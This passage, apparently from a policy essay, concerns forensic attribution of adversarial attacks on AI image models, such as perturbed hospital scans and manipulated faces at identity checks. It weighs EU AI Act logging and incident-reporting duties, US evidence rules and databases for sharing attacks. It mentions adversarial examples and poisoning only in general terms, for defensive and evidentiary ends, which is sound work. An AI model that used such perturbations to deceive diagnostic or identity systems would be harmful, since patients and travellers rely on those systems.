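where *k* is the secret key, *H* the hash, *θ* the model's weights and *t* the time. A regulator could then check that the model in the laboratory is the one named in the record. The regulator would still have to trust the supplier to have hashed the model it was really running, unless an independent part of the system did this.

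A hash can identify an old model but not recreate it, so the supplier must also keep a copy of each version. A copy need not take much storage, since an image model with 100 million weights takes up about 400 megabytes at four bytes per weight.

### Limits on keeping health and biometric data

The exact input also raises the greatest privacy concerns. European data protection law treats health data and the biometric data used in identity checks as especially sensitive. It allows organisations to use such data when they need it for a legal claim, which should help a hospital justify keeping one suspicious scan. This exception is a much weaker justification for keeping an extra copy of every patient's scan in case someone attacked it.

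The EU's AI Act does not remove this difficulty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that data protection law still applies. It widens an exception that allows the use of sensitive data, but only to detect and correct bias. An organisation that uses the exception must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and can't pass the data to others. The amendments create no similar exception for investigating attacks.

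A hospital can reduce the conflict because it normally has to keep the original scan. Its software could hash the processed image that the model received, then process the archived scan again and compare the hashes. If they match, the hospital can delete the processed copy, since it can recreate it from the archived scan. If they differ, the hospital should keep the copy, which may be the only evidence of an attack between the archive and the model. If the attacker changed the scan before it reached the archive, the hashes will match, but the archive will contain the attacked image.

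This check requires preprocessing that gives exactly the same result each time, so the hospital would have to keep old versions of that software too. The check is also of little use at a border gate or bank that keeps no permanent archive of live faces. The operator could keep full inputs only from suspicious attempts, for a fixed period, but would then lose the inputs from any attack that looked normal at the time.

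### Logging, robustness and reporting under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lives, so that others can trace how they functioned. Suppliers and users must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. In the hospital example, the tumour was discovered after eight months, so the logs might already have been deleted.

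Article 12 requires a log to contain the exact input when a system that identifies people remotely finds a match in a database, but does not generally require this otherwise. If someone evades recognition with a manipulated picture, there is no match, so this rule does not require anyone to keep the picture.

Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly covers poisoned training data and adversarial examples, and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks where appropriate. A supplier could meet this duty with a robust model and a good detector without ever learning which tool an attacker used.

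*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives suppliers up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first, which is sensible because diagnosing an attack may take much longer. They must also investigate the incident. The Act's most direct protection for evidence inside the model is the requirement that suppliers tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

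For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so injuries to patients remain a matter for device regulators.

The amendments postponed most of these duties. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
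| Stand-alone systems on the Act's list, including some for biometrics and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other high-risk systems already in use when the rules start | Only after a significant change in design |
| Cars | Vehicle law applies instead of Articles 12, 15 and 73 |

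Article 73 still applies from its original date of August 2026, but according to Commission slides published by the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. A supplier therefore has no high-risk incidents to report under the Act before December 2027.

Even after the later dates, these duties will not cover every system. The list excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so the duties may never apply to an ordinary passport gate. They also might not apply to the hospital's model if it was in use before August 2028 and its design does not change significantly.

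Medical devices may get further exemptions. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives enough protection to limit duties such as those in Articles 12 and 15. A separate proposal from December 2025 would exempt medical devices from all of the Act's high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Whether or not the Act changes, a hospital that wants exact inputs and old model versions should require them in its contract with the supplier.

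### What a court would ask of an attribution method

In US federal courts, an expert who says that a particular tool produced an attack must show that the method used to identify it is reliable. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges can consider whether anyone has tested the method and other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards for using it, and how widely specialists accept it.

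The methods for identifying attacks would do reasonably well on testing and badly on the rest. Several have published error rates, but from laboratory images and fixed lists of tools. Suppose a method names the right tool in a share *a* of cases when the tool is on its list, and a share *u* of real attacks come from tools that are not. If the method always names a tool, the share of correct answers is

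(1 − *u*)·*a*.

Nicholson and Emanuele achieved 85% accuracy using JPEG compression. At that accuracy, if 30% of attacks came from unlisted tools, only about 60% of the answers would be right. Nobody knows this share, *u*, for attacks on hospitals, so nobody can give a court the error rate for those attacks.

Estimating a low error rate also takes many cases. Even if a method made no mistakes on 300 representative attacks, the result would support only 95% confidence that its error rate was below about 1%. There are far fewer than 300 documented perturbation attacks on hospitals.

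American rules are less clear when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, testimony that no evidence rule squarely prevents. To close this gap, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025, which would have applied the standards for experts to "machine-generated" evidence presented without an expert. According to LexBlog (2026), the drafters' example was a malpractice case in which an AI report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

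In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to go ahead with the proposal and redrafted it for further study. The committee (2026) reports that most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad a term, others disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary, and a few saw no problem to solve yet. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate.

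The draft's explanatory note is a useful guide for developers of attribution software. It advises judges to ask whether the training data suit the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. A classifier trained on everyday photographs would have trouble on both points if the evidence were a CT scan. The note also advises judges to consider which records the system keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it.

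According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect as of May. The committee scheduled a symposium on the subject for October 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The delay matters little if a forensic expert presents the diagnosis, because the existing rule already applies, but it matters more if a hospital manager gives the court only a printout naming the attack.

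The committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. For instance, an insurer might use a mask of the altered region to challenge a claimant's X-ray, and the claimant could respond with the hospital's original. Perturbations may fall outside the draft because they can be made without generative AI.

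The committee sees no urgent need for this rule because courts have faced few such disputes. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents said they had dealt with deepfake issues.

### Naming a tool and naming a person

Even if a court accepts that a particular tool produced an attack, it doesn't know who used the tool, because researchers and security testers use the same public software as criminals.

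Suppose access logs show that 40 employees could have altered the hospital's scan, and that one of them did. Investigators correctly identify the tool used to alter it and find a copy on one employee's computer. If 5% of staff have the tool for legitimate research, about two of the other 39 will also have it. Without other evidence, the chance that this employee is the attacker is only about one in three. Investigators would probably find the other copies if they searched all 40 computers, but they could easily accuse the wrong person if they stopped at the first match.

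The attack diagnosis can still help investigators decide what else to look for on a suspect's computer, such as a copy of the victim model or the original image.

### Shared collections of attacks

Several organisations share information about attacks on AI, but mostly as written descriptions. MITRE's ATLAS lists attackers' methods and describes cases, including demonstrations by researchers. A MITRE scheme also lets organisations exchange anonymised accounts of incidents. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, largely from the news, and the AI Vulnerability Database catalogues weaknesses in AI systems.

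These collections can help a hospital recognise a familiar kind of attack, but they are not designed for training classifiers on attacked inputs. A description of a perturbed scan doesn't contain the fine pattern a classifier needs.

Research datasets do contain attacked inputs, often labelled with the method that produced them. Ambati and colleagues' collection consists of perturbed photographs, and others contain edited scans, morphs or generated faces. But researchers made these examples themselves, with tools they chose. DARPA planned a database of toolchains that might have connected the two kinds of collection, but no such database seems to be public.

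Privacy is an obstacle to sharing real examples, since the attacked input may be a patient's scan. For perturbations, a hospital with the original could subtract it from the attacked version and share only the difference, which is also what Nicholson and Emanuele's classifier recognised best. Someone would first have to check that the difference does not reveal the patient's anatomy, because a perturbation can follow the outlines in an image. Subtraction would not protect people in morphs or face swaps, where the difference can show a face.
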